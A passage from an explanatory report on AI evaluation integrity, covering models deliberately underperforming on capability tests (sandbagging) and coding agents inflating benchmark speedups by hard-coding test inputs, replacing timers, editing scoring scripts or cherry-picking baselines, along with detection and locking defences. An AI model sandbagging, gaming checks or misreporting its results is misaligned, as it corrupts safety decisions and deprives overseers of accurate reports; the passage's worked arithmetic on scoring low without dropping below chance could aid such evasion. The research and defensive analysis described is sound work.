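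Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the shorter experiments, the researchers had instructed the AI to be supportive rather than to win people over. The studies therefore found effects on real users but did not test whether any system had learned to produce them.

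Evidence on dependence is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games and asked, four weeks after the study ended, whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 14 had gone back to the chatbot and 6 were still using it, while 40 had gone back to the word games and 26 were still playing. In this sample, the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games.

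Continued use of an AI system after a study ends is only a rough sign of dependence, and dependence is different from losing a skill. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that current measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of feeling dependent. How often people used a chatbot, and how their use changed over time, seemed more informative than session length. A developer who relied on session length could miss dependence in a user who opens the chatbot for a minute before every decision.

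## Can a model hide its abilities when they are first measured?

Developers measure a new model's capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs, and later use the results as a baseline for judging newer versions. A model that scores low on purpose distorts both the choice of safeguards and the later comparisons.

### What the first score decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

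According to OpenAI, its advisory group reviews a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and whether they work. OpenAI also publishes its findings with each frontier model, so anyone can compare them from one model to the next. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published plans that depend on such tests.

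Further testing can change the assessment. OpenAI first judged only that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* reports that, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating, so it needed stronger safeguards.

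OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before staff use a model for real work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. Staff use raises the risk because it gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Outside testers also examine the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews warnings from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

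These rules are still changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Under such a rule, measurements would matter well before training ends.

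To see the effect of a low first score, suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The first version of a model can solve 60% of the tasks, and the second can solve 65%.

| What the models do | First score | Second score | Extra safeguards | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions do their best | 60% | 65% | For both | 5 points |
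| Only the first version hides 20 points | 40% | 65% | For the second only | 25 points |
| Both versions hide 20 points | 40% | 45% | For neither | 5 points |

If only the first version holds back, the developer releases it without the safeguards it needed and later reports five times the true growth. If both versions hold back equally, both scores are 20 points too low, so the growth figure is correct, but neither version gets the safeguards. Comparing versions therefore can't detect underperformance that stays the same from version to version.

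A low first score keeps the first version of a model under the threshold, but it can also draw the attention the model is trying to avoid, because it makes the second version's improvement look alarming. A developer who wants to advertise rapid progress might welcome that jump.

The first measurement can understate a model's abilities even if the model has no plan to hide them. Taylor and colleagues note that training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it. Training a model not to refuse requests may teach it to give poor answers instead. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail tests of dangerous abilities. Sometimes the testers haven't found the prompts or tools that bring out the model's best work. Only some of these cases count as sandbagging in the sense of deliberate underperformance.

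### From instructions to incentives

The best-supported finding is that models can underperform when told to. According to Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models could do this on some tests while performing normally on others.

Not every model complies. Cacioli gave the instruction to three small models and asked them 500 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in economics fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.6% in the same subject without the instruction and 54.8% with it. Qwen and the third model, Phi-3.5-mini, mostly gave the same answers with the instruction as without it. They may have resisted the instruction or not understood what it required.

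A model could also have a reason to underperform. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026), before answering test questions, models read a document about the consequences of their results. In the control condition, they read that a low score would lead to the removal of abilities, so they had a reason to do well. In the other conditions, they read that a high score would.

A simple warning against scoring high lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model on any test. More persuasive documents had a much larger effect. The table compares accuracy in the control condition with accuracy under the most persuasive document.

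| Model | Arithmetic | School mathematics problems | Science and technology questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% → 26.5% | 94.7% → 17.5% | 80.3% → 57.3% | 87.2% → 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% → 4.0% | 93.2% → 39.8% | 81.8% → 68.2% | 82.9% → 54.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% → 8.3% | 96.0% → 23.2% | 73.5% → 33.3% | 86.6% → 0.0% |

An evaluator who tried only the simple warning would have concluded that these models don't respond to such incentives. The effect also depends on the task. On 78% of the science questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in the control condition, its written reasoning showed an intention to underperform, but it submitted the correct answer anyway. On arithmetic, the models nearly always did underperform when their reasoning showed that intention.

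It is less clear that the models were acting on an incentive. The persuasive documents argued for underperforming, so the models may have treated them as instructions. Chaudhary rejects this explanation, citing 2,419 questions that models got wrong only after reading the persuasive document. Replacing the model's reasoning with its reasoning from the control condition restored the correct answer in almost every case. But the replacement reasoning already contained the correct answer, so the swap would probably have corrected the error whatever its cause. All three models date from 2024, and current models may respond differently.

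Less evidence exists on whether models hide their abilities when they have neither an instruction nor an obvious reason to do so. In 2024 Meinke and colleagues found that some models deliberately underperformed without being explicitly told to. Cacioli calls this behaviour spontaneous, but Taylor and colleagues describe the scenarios as crafted, and a crafted scenario can give a model a reason to underperform even without an instruction.

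*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related behaviour, in which models behave well only when they suspect that someone is watching. It tested 13 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before answering. None reliably behaved this way. Some refused to misbehave out of honesty, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. However, the study looked for hidden misconduct, and a model that doesn't hide misconduct might still hide an ability.

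Underperformance can also affect training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out an ability. It also found that some frontier models reason about doing this when they have enough information about their training.

### Scoring worse than a guess

Doctors who treat concussion face a similar problem. Athletes may take a test of memory and reaction time before the season, so that a doctor can compare the result with one from after a blow to the head. An athlete who wants to keep playing has a reason to score low on the first test. Suppose an athlete would score 90 when healthy and 75 with a concussion. If they deliberately score 78 before the season, the injury will look like a drop of 3 points instead of 15, and they may return to play too soon.

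Cacioli explains that psychologists can recognise some people who do badly on purpose by using questions with a fixed set of options. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as by guessing. Someone who scores much worse than that probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with two options each, a guesser gets about 50 right and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting 35 or fewer.

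A score below chance is strong evidence, but few people who fake a poor result score that low. The arithmetic explains why. Suppose each question has $n$ options. A model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. It deliberately gets a share $q$ of the questions it knows wrong. Its expected score is

$$k(1-q) + \frac{1-k}{n}.$$

This is lower than the chance score of $1/n$ only if

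$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

On a multiple-choice test with two options per question, a model's expected score falls below chance only if it deliberately gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it knows the answers to. The threshold is 75% with four options and 90% with ten. These thresholds don't depend on how much the model knows.

A model rarely needs to score as low as chance to stay under a threshold. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers on a test with ten options per question. If it does its best and guesses the rest, it will score about 64%. If it deliberately gives wrong answers to 40% of the questions it knows, it will score about 40%, which is safely below a threshold of 50% but still four times the chance score.

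Cacioli's experiment with the three small models tested this method. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%, and the test could reliably detect scores of about 6% or less. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6% in law.

The method failed for different reasons in different models. Qwen and Phi barely underperformed, so there was little to detect. They were able to avoid correct answers, however, and scored between 2.4% and 12.0% when Cacioli asked them to choose the option least likely to be right. They evidently didn't take "underperform" to mean the same thing.

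Llama underperformed by favoring certain answer positions, not by avoiding correct answers. It chose the fifth option 31.8% of the time and the sixth 26.1% of the time, almost regardless of their content. This pulls a score towards chance, but not below it. Imitating a weaker model should not push a score below chance either, because even a model that knows nothing will get about one question in ten right.

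Llama's habit of choosing the fifth option suggested another warning sign. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) repeated the experiment with the options in a different order. When told to underperform, Llama chose the fifth option 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the new one. In the new order, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer came fifth and 4.3% when it came first. Its normal accuracy was 38.0%.

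An evaluator could look for this pattern without access to the model's internals. But it appeared in only one small model, and Cacioli did not measure how often honest models would show something similar under pressure. A more capable model might underperform without favouring any position.

Testing for below-chance scores could still catch larger models that give too many wrong answers. In Chaudhary's experiment, GPT-4o-mini got 4.0% of 600 multiple-choice arithmetic questions right, which is far below chance if each question had ten options or fewer. If its wrong answers were valid choices, the model must have been avoiding the right ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 26.5% would look like guessing on a test with four options.

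Psychologists usually combine several tests instead of relying on one very low score. Suppose each of three checks catches 40% of people who are holding back and wrongly flags 5% of those who are not, and that their errors are independent. Flagging everyone who fails at least one check catches 78% but wrongly flags 14%. Flagging only those who fail at least two catches 35%, slightly fewer than a single check, but reduces false alarms to 0.7%. For AI models, it is hard to find several checks that work and don't all fail for the same reason.

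### An audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well auditors can find hidden abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one test. This team knew the models' true scores because it could restore their full performance. A second team, the auditors, had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them.

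Two of the models in the final game underperformed, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, but the first team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. Baobab used too many double negatives, for example, and Maple sometimes switched languages.

The auditors first played a trial game with simpler models. In the final game, they had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could also train them.

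| Round | Underperforming models caught | Honest models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the auditors judged only Oak correctly. They wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After the second phase, they correctly concluded that Cedar was holding back and Maple was not, but they no longer thought Oak was holding back. They had judged two of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would get on average.

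These figures somewhat understate how well the auditors did. To win, they had to assign a probability of underperformance of at least 90% to every model that was holding back and at most 50% to every honest one. Taylor and colleagues suspect that this rule encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their estimates. Ten models and one team of auditors are also too few to estimate how often such methods work in general.

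Reading the models' answers had worked fairly well in the trial, where one model sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. In the final game, Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious.

Honest models attracted suspicion too. Software that read Baobab's answers flagged its 49.9% accuracy on a hard science test as a possible sign of careful planning, because the figure was so close to half. Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors already knew to be honest, with extra layers added that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

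The auditors also tried different prompts, expecting a model with hidden abilities to improve more than an honest one. But Cedar improved less than some honest models. Some prompts that should have made no difference raised honest models' scores, and each model responded to different prompts, so the auditors never found a good way to tell whether an improvement was suspicious.

A more promising method used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The auditors trained them to tell whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and Cedar was in fact underperforming on many of those tests. However, the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and did not work on Oak. The auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result for Cedar. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that examining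 more closely which words triggered the probes could have given the auditors more confidence in some of them, though high confidence would still have been hard to justify.

The game was harder than some real audits would be, because the first team trained its models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that had to decide for itself when to hold back might reveal in its written reasoning that it was doing so. Taylor and colleagues thought in December 2025 that current models probably couldn't avoid detection reliably without special training, but they gave no strong assurance. However, Cacioli reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that, 16 to 36% of the time, frontier models could underperform without alerting software that monitored their reasoning.

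### Disturbing the model

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. Noise normally makes a model worse. But if a model is holding back, the noise may disrupt whatever causes this before it damages the ability itself, and the score will rise. Cacioli attributes the idea to Tice and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that it could reveal hidden abilities.

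After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak. They calculated an improvement ratio,

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma} A(\sigma)}{A(0)},$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the model's accuracy with an amount of noise $\sigma$, and $A(0)$ is its accuracy without noise. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were holding back and 1.038 where they were doing their best. For a model that scores 40% without noise, this would mean a best score of 43.8% or 41.5%. Models that had merely received an instruction to underperform had typically reached a ratio of about 2, so success with them was a poor guide to success with Cedar and Oak.

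Honest performance probably gives a ratio above 1 because the formula uses the best of several noisy results. The spread within each group, 0.116 for hidden ability and 0.076 for honest performance, was also larger than the gap between the two averages. If both groups followed a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of hidden-ability cases and wrongly flag about 36% of honest ones. If 5 of 100 test results involved a hidden ability, an evaluator using this cutoff would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag 34 of the other 95.

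In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off selected parts of a language model instead of disturbing all of it. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Heads often work in groups, which the researchers identified by how closely the heads' activity varied together.

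One study compared four models when they answered questions honestly and when they deliberately underperformed, using four methods of grouping the attention heads. Connections within the groups were weaker during underperformance in all 16 comparisons. The differences were small, with the smallest at 0.31 percentage points, but all were larger than the changes from rewording the honest prompt, which never exceeded 0.24 points.

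Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group. In all 16 comparisons, this recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points, and a general disturbance would probably have lowered it more.

To choose the heads, however, the researchers needed both honest and underperforming answers from each model. An evaluator with a suspiciously low score may have only one kind of answer and be unable to tell which. The evaluator could ask the model to underperform and look for heads whose activity changes, but a model that underperforms for another reason might use different heads.

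Haroen and colleagues tried to change what a model, Kimi K2.6, believes about the test. They instructed it to put sales ahead of honesty, but only when it was confident that nobody was monitoring it. They then gave it a memo stating that monitoring was off. At first the model treated the memo as a possible trick and withheld unwelcome facts from customers in only 11% of conversations. After further training on invented documents that made the memo more believable, it withheld such facts in 90%.

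The same training approach might encourage a model to show an ability that it hides during tests, but it can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. In one set of programming tasks, cheating rose from 3% to 32% even when the model had been told that monitoring was on. An evaluator who used this method to measure an ability would need to check that the training had not created part of that ability.

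### Training on a worked example

The most effective method in the auditing game was also one of the simplest. The auditors fine-tuned the model under investigation, training it further to reproduce a stronger model's correct solution to one test question. They then gave the fine-tuned model the rest of the test.

Cedar improved on many tests, and it improved more on those where it had hidden more of its ability. Its scores rose above those it reached when the first team restored its full performance. The auditors caught it this way in the second phase. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game and found that a single example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

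A solution to a different kind of task sometimes helped as well. An example from the hard science test raised Cedar's score on hacking challenges by 17 percentage points. The same example had little effect on Oak, which underperformed only on hacking. An evaluator with worked examples only for harmless tasks could therefore miss a model that hides only a dangerous ability. General training to stop models refusing requests improved neither model's performance.

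Honest models can also improve when shown an example. One example raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 percentage points, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The honest reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, an example brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the winning moves.

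Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this training to remove underperformance rather than to prove that it occurred. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know what the model can do, and doesn't need to know why it first scored low. False alarms make the method unreliable as a test for sandbagging, but they matter much less here, because training that improves a model that wasn't sandbagging still gives the developer a fuller measure of its abilities.

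It is unclear how much of the improvement was hidden ability and how much is new. Oak gained about 35 points from the worked example, but only 13 when the first team restored its full performance. The auditors' procedure also favoured high scores, because they trained on the example many times and kept the best version. A figure that is somewhat too high may be an acceptable precaution for a threshold decision.

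A score measured after training on worked examples is less suitable as a baseline for growth than as a guide to safeguards. In the earlier example, the first version could solve 60% of the hacking tasks but scored 40%. Suppose that a worked example raises its score to 70%, and the developer applies the right safeguards. If the second version then solves 65% without any such training, its ability will seem to have fallen by 5 points when it has really risen by 5. To measure growth, the developer would have to give both versions the same examples and the same amount of training, and even then one version might learn more than the other.

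Good examples may also be hard to get. The auditors used solutions from a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model in a field would have to get them from people. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no solution that everyone accepts as correct. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge results, but there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a good attempt.

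Fine-tuning has worked best at restoring hidden abilities in models that researchers trained to underperform, and these abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Such a model might do well on any task that looks like training and continue to underperform elsewhere. A high score after fine-tuning is good evidence that the model can now do the task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't.

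## What goes wrong when an agent controls the before-and-after comparison?

An agent hired to make a program faster usually has access to the old code, the new code and the software that times them. Its score is normally the speedup,

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}},$$

where $T_{\text{old}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ are the two running times. If the old code takes 10 milliseconds (ms) and the new code takes 8, the speedup is 1.25. If the agent slows the old code to 20 ms, the speedup becomes 2.5, although the new code is no faster than before.

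Reporting a false time of 4 ms for the new code would also give 2.5. As with the tutor's tests, repeating the final measurement would expose the false time but not the slowed reference.

A baseline can also be too slow without anyone having tampered with it.

### A slow baseline that no agent chose

In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, a model takes code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and rewrites it as a kernel, a low-level program for graphics chips. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, counting the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each task. Under the usual rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43. With a more realistic baseline and stricter tests of correctness, its average fell to 0.88. Its best kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but they lost more speed on the rest than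 they gained on those.

The new baseline differs from the old one by a single setting. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices much faster by rounding the numbers a little more coarsely. The original benchmark left this mode off when timing PyTorch, so a kernel that used it looked very fast, even though any PyTorch user could have had the same gain by changing one line of code.

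The stricter tests address a different problem, kernels that give the right answer only on the original test inputs. Those inputs were all numbers between 0 and 1. One task was to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the exact size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, which is correct when nothing is negative. Its speedup was 374. KernelBench averages are geometric means, so over 100 tasks this one result raises the average by about 6% compared with a speedup of 1. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative inputs exposed the shortcut.

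The effect of each correction depends on the task. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90. On chains of several operations, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. Those chains spend much of their time on matrix multiplication, which TF32 speeds up. Simple operations benefit less from TF32 but offer easier shortcuts.

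Of the 250 tasks, the new baseline alone affected 53, the hidden tests alone affected 29, and both affected 6. These counts are hard to compare because they used different criteria. A task counted as affected by the baseline only if some model's speedup fell by at least half, but it counted as affected by the hidden tests if even one kernel failed a hidden test.

The models took the shortcuts, but most of the inflation came from the benchmark's design, and agents could benefit from the baseline without influencing it.

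The right baseline is also debatable. Zhang and colleagues also asked for kernels in another number format, BF16, and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the chains of operations. PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default for BF16. They left out PyTorch's automatic compiler, partly because it fails on some programs, and expect that including it would have made the models look worse on the harder tasks.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to forbid coarser rounding on both sides. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a study of agents that repeatedly revise their own work. Their best system beat PyTorch on 47 of the 50 largest KernelBench tasks. That doesn't contradict the 0.88, because the system used a newer model, had up to 100 attempts per task and received feedback after each one. The result also doesn't show whether a kernel beats PyTorch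 with TF32 on, which is what a user who is happy with TF32 wants to know.

### Trying the easy settings first

One check on a suspicious baseline is to see how much of the agent's gain someone could get without touching the code. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, did this for 32 tasks, most of them adapted from scientific programs. An agent's score on a task is the share of running time it saves,

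$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}}\right),$$

so going from 10 ms to 8 earns 0.2. If the old code took 20 ms, the same new code would earn 0.6.

For their configuration-only baseline, Liu and colleagues tried up to three changes on each program. They first turned on the compiler's strongest standard optimizations, then turned on the program's own option for processing several numbers at once, then matched the number of parallel threads to the number of processor cores. They decided on this procedure before running anything, so they could not choose a baseline to suit the results.

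The new baseline lowered the average scores of 16 agents only slightly, by between 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 67.4% to 66.3%. On 23 of the 32 tasks, the recipe either did not apply or brought no useful gain. On eight of those 23, the stronger compiler settings changed the program's numerical output, so the result failed the correctness check.

The exception was GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. Changing its settings alone made it 2.23 times faster. In three separate runs, GPT-6 Astra made it 2.18 to 2.21 times faster than the original program, which is no improvement over a well-configured one. This task accounted for 1.70 of the 2.12 points that GPT-6 Astra lost on average over the three runs.

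Liu and colleagues also submitted every original program to the scoring system as if it were an agent's work. The speedups should all have been 1, and they ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. Any before-and-after comparison could include this test, which takes little effort. If something had slowed the reference, the test would reveal it, because the unchanged program would show a speedup above 1.

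### What agents tamper with

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 235 kernel-writing tasks from the chipmaker Nvidia. Before releasing it, they ran a team of AI agents on every task and checked the submissions for cheating, using automatic tests and a language model that read the code. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%.

| What the submission did | Number rejected |
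|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Moved work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer did not cover | 100 |
| Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 |
| Other methods | 29 |

All of these make the new kernel look faster than it is or let it skip work, and none slows the old code. But the agents had little opportunity to slow it, because Lin and colleagues prepare the reference times separately and calculate the score afterwards from a baseline they don't release. So we can't tell from this result what agents would do if they could access the reference.

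The largest group, submissions that use less precision, is also the most debatable. They count as cheating here, whereas Zhang and colleagues responded to a similar trick by giving the baseline the same advantage. The other methods account for about 8% of all submissions, if each submission appears in the table only once.

In the case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* mentioned earlier, an agent tampered with the reference by editing the recorded baseline time. A kernel could also affect the reference less directly. Tam and colleagues report that kernels in their study tried to change settings that apply to the whole running process, including the one that controls TF32. If a kernel switched off a fast mode and the reference ran next in the same process, the reference would be slower even though its code hadn't changed. They give this as one reason for their safeguards, but they don't count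 the attempts or establish that any kernel was meant to slow the reference. A kernel might change the same setting just to make itself faster.

### Measuring the distance to a hardware limit

Lin and colleagues think speedup is the wrong measure even when nobody cheats. In their data, speedup had almost no correlation with how close a kernel came to the fastest time the chip allows. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as that limit.

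They calculate the limit, $T_{\text{SOL}}$ (for "speed of light"), from the amount of arithmetic a task needs and the amount of data it has to move:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

Suppose a chip can do 2 trillion operations and move 1 trillion bytes per second. A task with 8 billion operations and 3 billion bytes needs at least 4 ms for the arithmetic and 3 ms for the data. The chip can do both at once, so the task takes at least 4 ms.

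The score combines this limit with a preset baseline time $T_b$ and the new kernel's time $T_k$:

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}.$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With a baseline of 10 ms and a limit of 4 ms, a kernel that takes 8 ms scores $6/(4+6) = 0.6$.

The limit is out of the agent's reach, but the score still depends on the baseline. If the baseline rose to 20 ms, the same kernel would get $16/(4+16) = 0.8$. The formula caps the benefit of a slow baseline, since no score can exceed 1, but a slow enough baseline would bring any kernel close to 1. The protection comes from keeping the baseline away from the agent. (An external limit can do more in other designs.)

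The limit does help catch cheating on the new measurement. Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate when a kernel appears to beat the limit, for example by running in 3 ms when the limit is 4 ms. The kernel may be cheating, or someone may have calculated the limit wrongly. An honest kernel could also occasionally beat the limit by exploiting a pattern in the data, because the calculation considers only the size of the inputs and not their values. The check would not catch a false time of 5 ms, because that is above the limit.

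### Freezing, restoring and locking

The simplest way to protect a reference time is to measure it before the agent starts and never measure it again. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, timed PyTorch once for each of four kernel tasks and used those times throughout. They did this because timings on graphics chips vary with temperature and clock speed, and because compiling and running new kernels can disturb a reference timed alongside them, not because they were worried about deliberate manipulation. Fixing the time also prevents the agent from slowing the reference, as long as the agent had no access before the measurement.

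A frozen baseline time makes the comparison inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose the chip runs 10% slower on the day the new program is timed, so that it takes 8.8 ms instead of 8 ms. Against the frozen 10 ms, the speedup is 1.14. If the old program ran on the same day, it would take 11 ms and the speedup would still be 1.25. Liu and colleagues therefore time the old and new programs alternately on the same machine, which cancels out any slowdown that affects both. Because the old program then runs after the agent has finished its work, it has to be a clean copy, and the new program must not be able to change the conditions the old one runs under.

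Tam and colleagues protect those conditions by recording the relevant settings and restoring them before they time the reference, though this works only for settings they thought to record. They also reject kernels that change forbidden settings, and they inspect the code for attempts to alter the timing functions or the reference itself.

Locking goes further by keeping the scoring code where the agent can't change it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks and let them edit every file in their workspace, including the scoring script. The prompt asked for a better result and did not suggest tampering. The agents changed the scoring procedure in half of all runs. When the researchers scored the runs with a clean copy of the script stored outside the workspace, the agents kept trying, but none of their changes affected the score.

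The figure of one half is a poor guide to current agents. The study used two small, old models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion). It counted any change to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever the change was for. The figure also combines two types of agent, so it would be one half if one type always edited the script and the other never did.

The evidence that locking works is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how often agents try to tamper with the score. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a scripted attacker that tried to tamper in every run, and it always succeeded without the lock and never with it. However, locking the scoring script didn't stop the attacker from training on the test data. Preventing that required a separate block on the files.

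Locking the script increased the typical running time by 25 to 31% for agents that chose their own edits. The full set of protections added only about 2% for a control that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger.

Freezing, restoring and locking all preserve whatever baseline the designer chose, so none of them would have corrected the original KernelBench, whose official procedure included the slow setting.

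### When a research agent runs both sides

A research agent that invents a method usually also runs the older methods it is compared with. The agent decides which ones to include, how carefully to tune them, and which results to report. It can therefore make its own method look better than it is without tampering with a file or reporting a false number.

Results from Lu and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can change an apparent gain. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on its own programs, using a method that keeps and reuses the best ones. On the four kernel tasks, the trained model's kernels were on average 8.27 times as fast as PyTorch, but the untrained model's were already 5.9 times as fast. Compared task by task, the trained model's kernels were about 1.6 times as fast as the untrained model's and only about 1.03 times as fast as GPT-5.5's (both geometric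 means). Lu and colleagues report the speedups behind all these comparisons. An agent that reported only the 8.27-fold speedup over PyTorch would be telling the truth, but its readers would credit the training with a gain that came mostly from PyTorch being slow on these tasks.

The number of attempts matters too. Lu and colleagues also used their method to design computer chips, where less total wire is better, and compared it with GRPO, the standard training method described earlier. These are the results for a chip called superblue7.

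| Attempts allowed | Wire length with GRPO | Wire length with the new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707.16 | 551.07 | 22% |
| 4 | 707.16 | 549.45 | 22% |
| 16 | 549.55 | 547.43 | 0.4% |

All three rows give both methods the same number of attempts, so each is a fair comparison. But a reader who saw only the first row would think the new method was far better on this chip, while a reader who saw only the last would think the two were practically equal. An agent could go further than choosing which row to report, and give its own method sixteen attempts but the baseline only one.

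Choosing among repeated measurements can make a program seem to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose two identical programs have running times that are normally distributed with the same average and a standard deviation of 3% of that average. An agent times each program ten times, then reports two real measurements, the slowest time for the "old" program and the fastest for the "new" one. The slowest of ten will be about 4.6% above average and the fastest about 4.6% below, so the reported speedup will be about $1.046/0.954 = 1.10$.

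Such selection is hard to detect from the final report, because the runs that would reveal it are missing. Researchers can prevent much of it by deciding in advance which runs will count. When an equipment failure stopped a run in *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a new run specified beforehand and used that result whatever it was. They also plan to release every run, including the failed and replaced ones.

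Another safeguard is to use a reference that comes from outside the experiment. On machine-learning competitions, Tam and colleagues score an agent by

$$100 \times \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{gold}} - s_0},$$

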